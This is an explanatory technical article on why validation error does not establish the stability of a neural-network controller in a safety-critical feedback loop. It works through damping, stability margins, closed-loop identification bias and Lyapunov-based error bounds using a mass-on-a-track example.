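# Why validation error is not enough to certify a neural network inside a safety-critical control loop

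## What does validation error measure, and what must a control loop do?

A neural network controller is a program that takes measurements from a machine and computes the commands that steer it, using a formula that engineers have fitted to data instead of deriving by hand. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control (2026)* describes such networks as widespread in control theory and aerospace. Some of the machines they control are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can injure people or destroy equipment. Developers usually judge a trained network by its validation error, which is its average error on recorded examples kept out of training. This practice comes from machine learning and works well for tasks like labelling photographs, where one output doesn't affect the next input. But each output of a controller moves the machine and so helps determine the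 controller's next input. Control engineers have their own, older ways of judging whether such a system behaves as it should.

### Training a network and scoring it

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. The input layer receives the data, hidden layers transform them, and the output layer produces the result. Adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly each neuron influences the next. In *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021) used networks with five hidden layers of 32 neurons each to control an unstable relative of Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow. A network of that shape with 64 inputs and two output commands has 6,370 adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards.

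Supervised training needs examples with the right answers attached. For a controller, each example pairs a state (the numbers that describe the machine at one moment, such as position and velocity) with the command that a trusted reference controller gives in that state. The reference can be a human operator, an existing controller or a slow calculation. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues took the last course. They drew starting states at random, solved numerically for the cheapest way to bring the system to its target from each one, and recorded the state and the command at points along every solution. An optimisation routine then adjusts the weights to make the mean squared error (MSE) as small as it can:

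MSE = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖û(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ)‖²

Here N is the number of examples, xᵢ is the i-th recorded state, u(xᵢ) is the reference command in that state, and û(xᵢ) is the network's command. The double bars denote the size of the difference when there is more than one command.

A network with thousands of weights can match its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones, so developers hold some examples back for testing. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues drew new starting states, computed 400 further trajectories from them and scored each network on the resulting 66,060 points. The new starting states matter because neighbouring points on one trajectory are nearly identical, and a random split would put near-copies in both the training and held-out sets. Many developers keep two held-out sets, one for choosing between candidate networks and one for a final check. Both contain recorded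 states, so the distinction makes little difference to a control loop.

A low mean squared error (MSE) can hide a large error in a single state. A network that is off by 0.01 in every one of 10,000 held-out states has an MSE of 0.0001. So does a network that is exactly right in 9,999 of them and off by 1 in the last. Reporting the largest error alongside the mean would distinguish the two networks, and Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues do report it. But they conclude that both figures are insufficient for control design, and call for tests in which the network controls the system.

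### What feedback does

Cruise control is a familiar example of a control loop. The driver chooses a speed, called the set point. A sensor measures the actual speed, and the controller compares the two and computes a throttle position. The car is the plant, meaning the physical system being controlled. A hill is a disturbance, meaning an influence on the plant that the controller did not cause. The plant and controller form a closed loop when the controller's output changes what the sensor measures next and that measurement returns to the controller. If the measurement does not return to the controller, the loop is open.

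Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, a standard textbook, write the car's motion as

m · dv/dt = F − Fd

where m is the mass, v the speed, F the driving force at the wheels and Fd the combined resistance of slope, rolling friction and air. Their controller adds two terms. One is proportional to the present speed error and the other to the running total of that error over time. In their simulation a car travelling at 20 m/s meets a 4° slope. The throttle moves from 0.17 to almost full, the speed error stays below 1 m/s, and the car is back at its set point after 20 seconds. The controller has no information about the hill. It corrects for it anyway, because the hill changes the measured speed.

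The same circularity also causes problems. The throttle changes the speed, the speed changes the error, and the error changes the throttle, so one has to analyse the loop as a whole. Delays make this harder. A radiator keeps giving off heat after the boiler switches off, so a thermostat has to switch the boiler off before the room reaches its target, or the room will overheat. A correction that arrives late enough pushes the plant in the direction it is already moving, which reinforces an oscillation instead of damping it. Åström and Murray count oscillation and "even runaway behavior" among the drawbacks of feedback.

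### How engineers judge a loop

The usual first test is a step response: change the set point abruptly and record what the output does. Say the set point of a stationary car jumps to 10 m/s. The speed climbs, passes 10, peaks, sinks back, perhaps swings about the target a few more times, and levels off. Engineers read several numbers off that curve:

- Rise time is the time the output takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final value.
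- Overshoot is how far the peak passes the target, as a percentage of the step. (Åström and Murray measure it from the final value, which comes to the same thing when the output settles on the target.)
- Settling time is how long it takes before the output stays within 2% of its final value for good.
- Steady-state offset is the gap to the target that never closes.

The University of Alberta's *Example*, a teaching page on modelling a cruise control, requires a rise time under 5 seconds, an overshoot under 10% and an offset under 2%. With a target of 10 m/s, the speed must peak below 11 m/s and settle between 9.8 and 10.2 m/s. The page allows this much overshoot because it does little damage in a cruise control, but a surgical robot would need a much tighter limit.

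Overshoot depends on damping, and the standard second-order equation shows how. It describes a weight on a spring with friction and, approximately, a great many closed loops:

q̈ + 2ζω₀q̇ + ω₀²q = kω₀²u

The output is q, its dots stand for rates of change (velocity, then acceleration), u is the input and k is the ratio of final output to constant input. The natural frequency ω₀ sets the speed of the response and the damping ratio ζ sets its shape. For ζ between 0 and 1, the output after a step oscillates about its final value with frequency ω₀√(1−ζ²), while the swings shrink in proportion to exp(−ζω₀t). The first peak comes after half a cycle, at t = π/(ω₀√(1−ζ²)). Put that time into the shrinking factor and ω₀ cancels, which leaves the overshoot as a fraction of the final value:

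Mp = exp(−πζ/√(1−ζ²))

A damping ratio ζ of 0.5 gives an overshoot of 16%, and 0.1 gives 73%. To stay under the Alberta page's 10%, a loop needs a ζ of at least about 0.59. The settling time is roughly 4/(ζω₀), so a lightly damped loop also takes longer to settle. The overshoot disappears at ζ = 1, while the oscillation never dies out at ζ = 0 and grows when ζ is negative.

These formulas hold for linear systems, in which doubling the step doubles the whole response. A neural network makes the loop nonlinear, so the damping ratio describes the loop only near an equilibrium, where a linear approximation is good. A loop that overshoots by 5% after a small step may overshoot by a different percentage after a large one.

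An equilibrium is a state in which the loop stays if nothing disturbs it. It is stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that any motion starting within δ of the equilibrium remains within ε of it for all later time. It is asymptotically stable if such motions also converge to the equilibrium. A weight on a frictionless spring is stable but not asymptotically stable, because it oscillates forever after a push. Either property can be local, meaning that it holds only for small enough disturbances. For example, an aircraft may recover from a small gust but not from a large one.

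A stable loop can still be one small change away from instability, if the load is heavier than the designer assumed or the computer adds a delay. Margins measure that distance. To find them, engineers open the loop, send sine waves of different frequencies through controller and plant, and note how much each wave grows or shrinks (its gain) and how late it returns (its phase lag). In formulas, L(iω) stands for both effects at frequency ω. A wave that returns at its original size and half a cycle late would sustain itself once the loop closes. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain could rise before that happens, and the phase margin is the extra lag that would bring it about:

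gain margin = 1/|L(iω₁)|, where ω₁ is the frequency at which the lag is 180°

phase margin = 180° + arg L(iω₂), where ω₂ is the frequency at which |L(iω₂)| = 1

Åström and Murray give 2 to 5 as a reasonable gain margin and 30° to 60° as a reasonable phase margin.

One of their examples shows why engineers don't design a loop on a single score. The plant consists of three identical one-second lags in series, and the controller multiplies the error by a fixed gain K. After a unit step, the offset is 0.5 for K = 1, 0.33 for K = 2 and 0.17 for K = 5, so a designer who looked only at the offset would keep raising K. But the response also oscillates more as K rises. At K = 3 the gain margin is 2.67, which means the loop becomes unstable at K = 8. The phase margin at K = 3 is 41.7°, so an extra delay of about 0.7 seconds would also make the loop unstable.

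A loop can have large gain and phase margins and still perform poorly. Åström and Murray construct one with a gain margin of 266 and a phase margin of 70° whose step response oscillates badly because one of its two modes of oscillation has a damping ratio of 0.014. The loop tolerates a large change in gain alone or in phase alone, but only a small change in both together.

### Three places for a network

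A network can serve as the controller, turning the measured state into a command. *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks (2025)* distinguishes networks whose output depends on the current state from those whose output depends only on the time step. The second kind follows a fixed schedule whatever the plant does, so it has no feedback. A network can also add a correction to the output of a conventional controller.

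A neural network can also serve as an estimator, or virtual sensor, which infers a quantity that no sensor on the machine measures. Engineers have built virtual sensors to estimate the nitrogen oxides in engine exhaust and the load on heavy vehicles. The controller may then be entirely conventional, but it acts on the estimate, so errors in the estimate still feed back through the loop. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems (2025)* analyzes the stability of loops in which the virtual sensor is a recurrent network, which has an internal memory of past inputs.

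Finally, a neural network can serve as the model of the plant in a controller that plans ahead. In model predictive control, the controller uses a model to predict the results of candidate command sequences over a short horizon, picks the best sequence, applies its first command and starts again. *System Identification for Virtual Sensor-Based Model Predictive Control (2025)* combines two of these roles on a robot arm, with one network estimating the state and another predicting the outputs over the whole horizon in a single pass. Its training objective weights errors in the near future more heavily than distant ones, instead of taking a plain average. Validation error therefore measures errors in commands for a controller, in estimates for a virtual sensor, and in predictions for a plant model.

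### Two senses of "certify"

In control theory, a certificate is a mathematical object that proves a model has a given property. The best-known kind is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose steady decrease along every motion proves stability. In industry, certification is the formal acceptance of a system by an authority or assessor, as when an aviation regulator approves an aircraft design. A certificate can be part of the evidence for certification, but it covers only the model, and the authority must assess the real machine, which can have worn actuators, faulty sensors and software bugs.

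Validation error averages over recorded states, while the requirements on a control loop concern motion over time and often the worst case. Shuffling the recorded states would not change the MSE, but overshoot and stability depend on the order in which states occur. The loop fails if even one run from a plausible starting state diverges, however well the others go. The loop can also visit different states from those recorded. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, distinguishes the distribution of states in the offline data from the distribution that the loop visits once the network is acting on it. Lippi simulated a joint with nonlinear stiffness, using a network to correct the output of a conventional controller. Of 100 runs, 64 diverged. In the 36 that stayed stable, the network's MSE on the recorded data averaged 0.0001. Lippi had also switched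 the task from small movements to large ones, so the network's influence was not the only reason the states changed.

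## How can a very accurate network make a loop oscillate or go unstable?

Several things went wrong at once in Lippi's simulation, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused the divergence. A simpler machine separates the causes. Take a mass of 1 kg on a straight, frictionless track, with position x in metres and velocity v in metres per second. The controller pushes it with a force u. A load d, such as wind, pushes it too. Newton's second law gives

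x'' = u + d

where each dash stands for a rate of change, so x'' is the acceleration. The reference controller is

u = −(x − r) − 1.4v

with r as the target position. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the mass towards the target, and the second like friction. Substituting this command into Newton's law gives x'' + 1.4x' + x = r + d. Comparison with the standard second-order equation shows that ω₀ = 1 and 2ζω₀ = 1.4, so the damping ratio ζ is 0.7. The overshoot is then exp(−0.7π/√0.51), or 4.6%.

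### Three networks and their scores

Suppose engineers record this loop while the target stays fixed and the load follows a slow sine wave with a standard deviation of 1 newton and a period of about ten and a half minutes. The mass drifts until the spring term balances the load, so its offset from the target, x − r, nearly equals the load and has a standard deviation of 1 m. The mass's velocity has a standard deviation of only 0.01 m/s.

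Training on such records could produce any of these three networks:

A: û = −(x − r) − 0.4v

B: û = −(x − r) − 1.4v + 0.02

C: û = −(x − r) + 0.1v

The number that multiplies −v is the velocity gain. It should be 1.4, but A learned 0.4 and C learned −0.1. B has the right gains but a constant bias of 0.02 N.

Each network's error is its command minus the reference command. For A the error is 1.0v, with a mean square of 1.0² × 0.01² = 0.0001. For B it is always 0.02, with a mean square of 0.02² = 0.0004. For C it is 1.5v, with a mean square of 1.5² × 0.01² = 0.000225. The recorded commands have a variance of about 1, so each network accounts for more than 99.9% of that variance.

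When a network with velocity gain g drives the mass, the loop obeys x'' + gx' + x = r + d, so the damping ratio ζ is g/2. For A, ζ is 0.2, and the overshoot formula gives 53%. B keeps the reference damping, but the mass comes to rest 2 cm past the target, where −(x − r) + 0.02 = 0. For C, ζ is −0.05, so the oscillations grow as exp(0.05t) and double every ln 2/0.05 ≈ 14 seconds.

| Controller | Velocity gain | MSE | ζ | Response to a 1 m step in the target |
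|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 4.6% overshoot, settles in about 6 s |
| A | 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 53% overshoot, settles in about 20 s |
| B | 1.4 | 0.0004 | 0.7 | 4.6% overshoot, rests 0.02 m off target |
| C | −0.1 | 0.000225 | −0.05 | oscillation doubles about every 14 s |

A has the lowest validation error, C the second lowest and B the highest. But in the loop, B is the best of the three and C is dangerous. Under C, a swing grows from 1 cm to more than 1 m in about 92 seconds, even if the load varies as slowly as it did in the records.

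### Stability depends on slopes

To test the stability of an equilibrium, engineers linearise the loop there, which means replacing each curve by its tangent. Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, do this for a simulated quadcopter under network control. Their linearised loop is the matrix with entries

aᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ + Σₖ (∂fᵢ/∂uₖ)(∂Nₖ/∂xⱼ)

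where f stands for the plant's equations of motion and N for the network. The first term describes the plant alone. The second contains the network's slopes, meaning how much each command changes when a state variable changes slightly.

For the mass, the matrix has rows (0, 1) and (−1, −g). Each eigenvalue λ corresponds to a motion of the loop that grows or decays as exp(λt), and the eigenvalues satisfy λ² + gλ + 1 = 0. Their real part is −g/2, which is −0.7 for the reference controller and B, −0.2 for A and +0.05 for C. A positive real part means the motion grows, so the loop with C is unstable. B's constant bias has zero derivative, so it moves the equilibrium without affecting its stability.

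The MSE does not include the network's slopes with respect to the state, and the derivatives used in training are with respect to the weights. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) draws this distinction for networks that predict a chaotic system one step at a time from their own previous predictions, where the slopes with respect to the state also govern how fast errors grow. Training also involves chance, and Izzo and colleagues point out that repeated runs can produce different weights and therefore loops that behave differently.

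In A and C the slope error would become a large value error at higher speeds, but a network can also make the loop unstable with small errors in every state. A contrived fourth network does this by adding a fine ripple, 0.002·sin(1000v), to the reference command. The error never exceeds 0.002 N at any speed, and the MSE on the records is about 0.000002, a fiftieth of A's. But the ripple has a slope of 2 at v = 0, which changes the velocity gain there to 1.4 − 2 = −0.6 and makes the equilibrium unstable. The consequences are mild in this case because the ripple averages out at larger speeds. The mass ends up oscillating by less than 2 mm either side of the target, instead of coming to rest as it does in the reference loop.

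Theoretical guarantees therefore often assume more than a small error in the network's outputs. *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control* (2023) assumes that the learned controller's outputs and its Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each input, are both close to those of the original controller.

Another option is to fix the slopes by construction. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2022), in *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability*, start from a linear controller that is known to stabilise the target and add a network N from which they have subtracted its own value and slope at the target. Leaving aside the limits on the size of the command, one of their designs is

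û(x) = u_lin(x) + N(x) − N(x_f) − N′(x_f)(x − x_f)

where x_f is the target state and u_lin the linear controller. On the mass, subtracting N(x_f) would remove B's bias, and subtracting the slope term would remove the gain errors of A and C at the target. The local stability holds even if the network has trained badly. It says nothing about how far from the target the loop still recovers.

### The old controller shaped the data

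The recorded velocities are small because the reference controller damped the motion and the load changed slowly. Velocity therefore contributes only 1.4² × 0.01² = 0.000196 to the variance of the command. A network that ignored velocity would have an MSE of 0.000196, lower than that of either B or C. But in the loop it would provide no damping (ζ = 0), so the mass would oscillate forever after any push.

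Small velocities also make the velocity gain hard to learn. Suppose the recorded commands have random noise of 0.1 N and a least-squares fit uses 100 records. The typical error is 0.1/(1 × √100) = 0.01 in the position gain and 0.1/(0.01 × √100) = 1.0 in the velocity gain, which is the size of A's mistake. Learning the velocity gain as accurately as the position gain would take 10,000 times as many records.

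The flexibility of neural networks is not the cause of this problem. A PID controller, the standard industrial type, adds terms for the present error, its running total and its rate of change. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc, 2026) shows that this controller is exactly a recurrent network with three trainable weights. Gradient descent on a one-step-ahead loss reaches a single best set of gains from any starting point, provided that none of the three signals is a fixed combination of the others in the training distribution. The records of the mass only just meet the equivalent condition for offset and velocity. The paper also holds the distribution of states fixed, whatever the controller does, and does not claim that these gains stabilise the loop over a long run.

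The better a controller holds the plant still, the less engineers can learn from its records about how the plant and controller behave in motion. Lippi calls this the "Identifiability Trap". Engineers can escape it by making the plant move. If they recorded abrupt target changes until the velocities had a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, the MSE would be 0.25 for A, 0.0004 for B and 0.56 for C, which would rank the networks in the right order. More generally, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that copying a smooth, stabilising controller works well if its recorded states are sufficiently spread out, but that on narrow data the error in use can be exponentially larger than the error on the records. On a real machine, though, spreading the data may mean deliberately entering states that the controller is meant to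 avoid.

### Errors move the state

C's root-mean-square error on the records is √0.000225 = 0.015 N, about the weight of one and a half grams. A force of that size would hardly matter to the reference loop if it varied independently of the motion. With ζ = 0.7, a sinusoidal force of any frequency moves the mass by at most about 1 m per newton, so the error would move it by at most roughly 15 mm.

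C's error does not vary independently of the motion. It is 1.5v, so it always pushes in the direction in which the mass is already moving. An energy calculation makes the effect visible. With the target at rest and no load, let E = ½v² + ½(x − r)², the kinetic energy plus the energy in the imaginary spring. Its rate of change is

E' = v·x' ' + (x − r)·v = −g·v²

The reference controller removes energy at a rate of 1.4v², but C's error adds it at a rate of 1.5v². The loop therefore gains energy at a rate of 0.1v², and each swing is larger than the last. Larger swings reach higher speeds, which increase C's error.

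A is stable, but the same process takes it outside the range of its data. After a 1 m step in the target, the mass reaches 0.76 m/s under A, and the command is then wrong by 0.76 N, which is 76 times the root-mean-square error on the records.

This kind of failure can take time to appear. In one simulation of a Burgers-type flow by Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues, an accurate network kept the system close to the optimal path until about t = 15, after which the system became unstable. If the error grows slowly, a short test run and a good offline score may both look reassuring.

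### Averages hide rare states

Suppose the engineers' validation set did contain a fast movement, with one record in 10,000 taken at 0.5 m/s. C's command there is wrong by 0.75 N. Squaring this error and dividing by 10,000 adds 0.000056 to C's MSE, raising it to 0.00028, which is still below B's 0.0004.

Checking the largest error on the original slow records doesn't help much either. The sine-wave load produces speeds up to 0.014 m/s, so the largest errors are 0.014 N for A, 0.020 N for B and 0.021 N for C. A still has the smallest error, and B and C are almost tied.

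Averaging can also make the network wrong at the state it has seen most often. Izzo and colleagues computed optimal trajectories from many starting points to the same target. The target was by far the most common state in their data, since it appeared once in every trajectory. But the optimal command on arrival depends on the direction of approach, so the data paired this one state with many contradictory commands. A network that minimises squared error tends towards their average, which may not hold the plant still. If it doesn't, the target is not an equilibrium, and the loop behaves like B's, settling somewhere nearby if it settles at all. To prevent this, Izzo and colleagues replaced the command at the target with the one that holds the plant there.

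### A pointwise error ignores time

A validation example doesn't record when the command arrives. A network could reproduce the reference controller perfectly but run on a computer that delivers each command one second late. Its MSE on the recorded pairs would be zero. Even if the engineers compared each late command with the one due at that moment, the MSE would be only 0.0001, the same as A's, because the recorded commands change by only about 0.01 N in a second. In the loop, the one-second delay would make the mass oscillate with growing amplitude.

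Izzo and colleagues account for a delay τ by multiplying the network's part of the linearised loop by exp(−λτ). They then look for the smallest τ at which the real part of an eigenvalue λ reaches zero. For the mass, the equation becomes λ² + (gλ + 1)·exp(−λτ) = 0. A delay has almost no effect on slow motions, such as those in the records, and a large effect on fast ones.

Time causes a different problem for a network that serves as a model of the plant. If it predicts the state a tenth of a second ahead, then the prediction "no change" is already nearly right, and a good one-step score means little. Goodwin, Agüero and colleagues (2008), in *Robust Identification of Process Models from Plant Data*, give two models with a sampling period of 0.1 seconds whose transfer functions have these denominators:

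z² − 1.9025z + 0.9048

z² − 1.9120z + 0.9048

The middle coefficients differ by 0.5%. The first model is stable, but the second has a motion that grows as exp(0.5t), doubling every 1.4 seconds. In continuous time, the same two models have clearly different coefficients, 0.25 and −0.75. Goodwin and colleagues therefore recommend continuous-time models, or models that predict the change per unit of time instead of the next value.

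### Logs made under feedback can teach the wrong plant

A, B and C copied a controller whose command depended only on the recorded state. Learning the plant itself from the same logs is harder, because the controller was reacting to disturbances that nobody recorded. Control engineers call this closed-loop identification, and they knew it was difficult long before neural networks became common in control.

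Suppose an engineer wants to learn how strongly the force accelerates the mass, and fits x'' = b·u to the logs. The right answer is b = 1. Since x'' = u + d, least squares gives

b̂ = mean(x''·u)/mean(u²) = 1 + mean(d·u)/mean(u²)

The last term would average to zero if the load were unrelated to the command, but the reference controller pushes back against the load, so u ≈ −d and the term is almost −1. For the sine-wave load, b̂ is about 0.0001, which means that in this model pushing the mass has practically no effect.

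Validation error doesn't expose the mistake. The mass hardly accelerated during the recording, so the wrong model predicts its acceleration with an MSE below 0.00000001. With the correct value, b = 1, the MSE is about 1, because the model leaves out a load as large as the command. Held-out logs from the same loop contain the same correlation, so the wrong model has the lower error on them too, by just as much.

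More data of the same kind doesn't remove the bias. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) warns that direct identification, which fits a model to measured inputs and outputs as if there were no feedback, can fail to recover the true plant even with infinitely many records. Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, attribute the error to correlation between the input and the output noise, and show how a suitable noise model avoids it.

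Goodwin and colleagues describe an industrial case. In a continuous metal caster, a valve controls the height of molten metal in a mould. The company fitted models to logs of normal operation and used them to design a new controller, which performed very poorly. Two relations between valve position u and metal height y were present in the logs:

y = G·u + v (the plant G, with disturbance v)

y = −(1/C)·u + r (the controller C, rearranged)

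A fit recovers the plant when the target r varies strongly and the disturbance is weak, and the negative inverse of the controller, −1/C, when the disturbance dominates. Between these cases, it recovers a mixture of the two. The caster's models were close to −1/C. On the track, fitting position to force would be the same mistake. The slope is about −1, which wrongly implies that pushing the mass to the right moves it to the left.

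Sometimes a wrong model fits the logged data as well as the right one. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) analyses a plant whose next output depends on its present output and command, under a controller that makes the command a fixed multiple of the output. For example, if the plant is y(t) = y(t−1) + u(t−1) and the controller sets u(t) = −0.5y(t), every record satisfies y(t) = 0.5y(t−1), apart from noise. A model in which the command has no effect then fits exactly as well as the true one. Knowing the controller's gain doesn't help, but switching between two gains does. With u(t) = −0.8y(t), the true plant gives y(t) = 0.2y(t−1), while the false model still predicts 0.5y(t−1).

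Engineers often can't switch the feedback off to get cleaner data, but they can add a test signal. Lippi gives the example of a humanoid robot, which needs a working balance controller while it collects the data. Suppose engineers shake the mass with an extra force of 0.14 N (root mean square) at one cycle every 6.3 seconds, a frequency absent from the load. This produces an acceleration of 0.1 m/s². A fit to the whole log still gives b̂ ≈ 0.01, because the load dominates the data, but a fit to the test frequency alone gives b̂ = 1. Goodwin and colleagues obtained a good model of the caster by adding test signals and discarding most of the data.

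Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, a lecture at Linköping University, gives a formula for the bias of direct identification in linear systems. At each frequency,

|bias|² = (λ₀/Φᵤ) · (Φᵤᵉ/Φᵤ) · |H₀ − H|²

Here λ₀ is the variance of the random noise source, Φᵤ is the power of the command, and Φᵤᵉ is the part of that power due to noise returning through the controller. H₀ is the true filter that shapes the noise, and H is its model. The bias is small if the command is strong compared with the noise, if little of the command is a reaction to the noise, or if the noise model is accurate. In Enqvist's example, with 10,000 samples from a simple plant, a model with the right plant structure but a simplified noise model gives a biased estimate. The estimate becomes accurate when the model includes a noise model of the right form.

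An indirect method avoids the correlation by learning how the whole loop responds to its target signal, which is independent of the disturbances, and then using the known controller to work out the plant. Enqvist notes that this requires knowing the controller exactly, including any limits on its output, and that the estimates usually vary more. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) extends the method to neural networks. For linear plants, given a suitable model class and test signal, its estimate converges to the true plant whatever the noise spectrum. For nonlinear plants, the bias becomes much smaller but does not vanish.

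## Is there an error small enough to guarantee a stable loop?

A small enough error does guarantee a stable loop, but it must be the largest error over a whole region of states, not an average over recorded ones. If that largest error is below a threshold, the loop ends up within a distance of its target proportional to the error. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues stated this as a lemma in 2021, applying a standard result on disturbed systems to controllers learned from data.

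### A bound from the largest error

The lemma assumes that the reference loop is exponentially stable, which means that its distance from the target shrinks at least as fast as a decaying exponential. Such a loop has a Lyapunov function W. Write |x| for the distance of the state x from the target. Then there are positive constants k₁ to k₄ such that

k₁|x|² ≤ W ≤ k₂|x|²

W' ≤ −k₃|x|² under the reference controller

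|∇W| ≤ k₄|x|

The constants k₁ and k₂ relate W to the squared distance from the target, k₃ measures how fast the reference controller reduces W, and k₄ limits how steeply W rises. L limits how much a one-unit change in the command can alter the plant's rate of change. δ is the largest difference between the network's command and the reference command within a distance R of the target.

With the network in control, the error can push W up at a rate of at most k₄Lδ|x|, so

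W' ≤ −k₃|x|² + k₄Lδ|x|

Far from the target the squared term dominates and W still falls. At distances below k₄Lδ/k₃ the error may dominate. To turn this into a guarantee, choose a number θ between 0 and 1 and require

δ < θ · k₃/(k₄L) · √(k₁/k₂) · R

Every motion that starts within √(k₁/k₂)·R of the target then approaches it exponentially for a while, and after a finite time stays for good within the distance

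B = k₄L/(θk₃) · √(k₂/k₁) · δ

Choosing θ near 1 allows a larger error and gives a smaller B, but the guaranteed approach is slower because its rate is (1−θ)k₃/(2k₂).

Control theorists call this property ultimate boundedness. It is weaker than asymptotic stability because the motion need not return to the target. The lemma limits the error at the target but doesn't require it to be zero, and even a small constant error keeps the plant slightly off target. The lemma also doesn't restrict the network's slopes, so the loop may keep oscillating within the distance B.

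### The bound on the mass

For the mass on the track, put the target at x = 0 and leave out the load. The state is the pair (x, v), and its distance from the target is √(x² + v²). A suitable Lyapunov function is

W = 1.414x² + xv + 0.714v²

which is the quadratic form of the matrix P = [[1.414, 0.5], [0.5, 0.714]]. Under the reference controller its rate of change is exactly −(x² + v²), so k₃ = 1. The eigenvalues of P give k₁ = 0.454 and k₂ = 1.675, k₄ is twice the larger one, or 3.35, and L is 1. As θ approaches 1, the threshold on δ approaches 0.155R and the final distance B approaches 6.4δ. With θ = 0.5 the threshold is half as large and B twice as large.

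Consider a network that has learned the reference controller with a ripple in position:

û = −x − 1.4v + 0.01·sin(200x)

The recorded positions span about a metre, which covers many periods of the ripple, so the MSE is half of 0.01², or 0.00005. This is half the MSE of network A. But at x = 0 the ripple has a slope of 2, which changes the position gain from 1 to −1, so the spring term pushes the mass away from the target. A tiny offset doubles about every 1.3 seconds. The mass comes to rest where x = 0.01·sin(200x), about 0.0095 m to one side of the target. The lemma's bound, in the limit θ → 1, is 0.064 m.

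| Network | Largest error within distance R | Condition δ < 0.155R | Bound on final distance | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0R | never holds | none | returns to the target after large swings |
| B | 0.02 | holds if R > 0.13 | 0.13 | rests 0.02 m off target |
| C | 1.5R | never holds | none | oscillates with growing amplitude |
| Ripple | 0.01 | holds if R > 0.064 | 0.064 | rests 0.0095 m off target |

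Network C fails the lemma's condition however small the region is. Its error is 1.5v, and within a distance R of the target the speed v can reach R, so the largest error is 1.5R. This is nearly ten times the threshold, and shrinking the region reduces both by the same factor. Network A fails the condition for the same reason, although its loop is stable. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and failing it does not show whether the loop is stable.

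When the error vanishes at the target and grows no faster than c|x|, the inequality for W' proves a full return if c is below k₃/(k₄L), which is 0.30 here. This covers velocity gains from 1.1 to 1.7, although every positive gain is stable. The inequality's bound on the final distance is also pessimistic. A direct calculation for this linear loop shows that an error of at most δ, even one that varies over time in the worst possible way, cannot keep the offset above 1.1δ.

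### A test set finds only a lower bound

To use the lemma, an engineer needs δ, the maximum error over infinitely many states. A test set gives only δ_N, the largest error among N states, which can never exceed δ and may be far below it.

Suppose the error exceeds the threshold only in a pocket that takes up a millionth of the region. If the test states are drawn independently and uniformly from the region, the chance that all N of them miss the pocket is (1 − 0.000001)^N. With 66,060 states, as many as Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues used for their Burgers-type flow, that chance is 94%. Such pockets are easy to miss in high dimensions. A pocket with a tenth of the region's radius fills 1% of it in two dimensions, but only one part in 10⁶⁴ in the 64 dimensions of that flow model.

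Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues put this in general form. For independent test states,

Pr(δ > δ_N + ε) = Fᴺ

where F is the probability that the error in a single random state is more than ε below the maximum. Write δ⁺ for the lemma's threshold and suppose that δ_N is below it. Setting ε to the gap δ⁺ − δ_N, they obtain a probability of 1 − Fᴺ that the test set is accurate enough to establish boundedness. More test states bring this probability closer to 1, and so does a wider gap.

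The formula is hard to use to make an actual decision because F depends on δ, which the engineer doesn't know, and δ⁺ depends on a Lyapunov function for the reference loop. The formula also assumes that states are independent, but neighbouring points on a trajectory are not. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues offer the result as a qualitative explanation of why two networks with similar test errors can behave differently. To estimate δ, they prefer to search for bad states with an optimisation routine rather than sample states at random. The search is more efficient, but unless it is exhaustive, it still gives only a lower bound on δ.

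A limit on the error's slope would limit how far δ can exceed δ_N. If the error changes by at most S per unit of distance, and every state in the region lies within h of a tested one, then δ ≤ δ_N + S·h. The ripple's slope is at most 2, so to determine δ to within 0.001, h can be at most 0.0005. Covering a region of radius 1 that finely takes about six million test states in two dimensions, and the number grows exponentially with the dimension.

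### What an average over the expert's states can guarantee

The lemma does not apply to an average such as validation error. Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a network to copy an expert's commands, have studied how much such an average guarantees by itself.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gave an early answer for tasks in which each command is either right or wrong. Let ε be the probability that the network is wrong in a state that the expert visits, and let each step carry a penalty between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the network's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound contains T² because the network has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake at each of T steps, and that mistake can take it into unfamiliar states, where it may be wrong for all the remaining steps, up to T of them.

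This quadratic growth can occur. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a predictor that learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but then has to run on its own previous output. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the formula they quote gives about 47 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if no mistake led to others.

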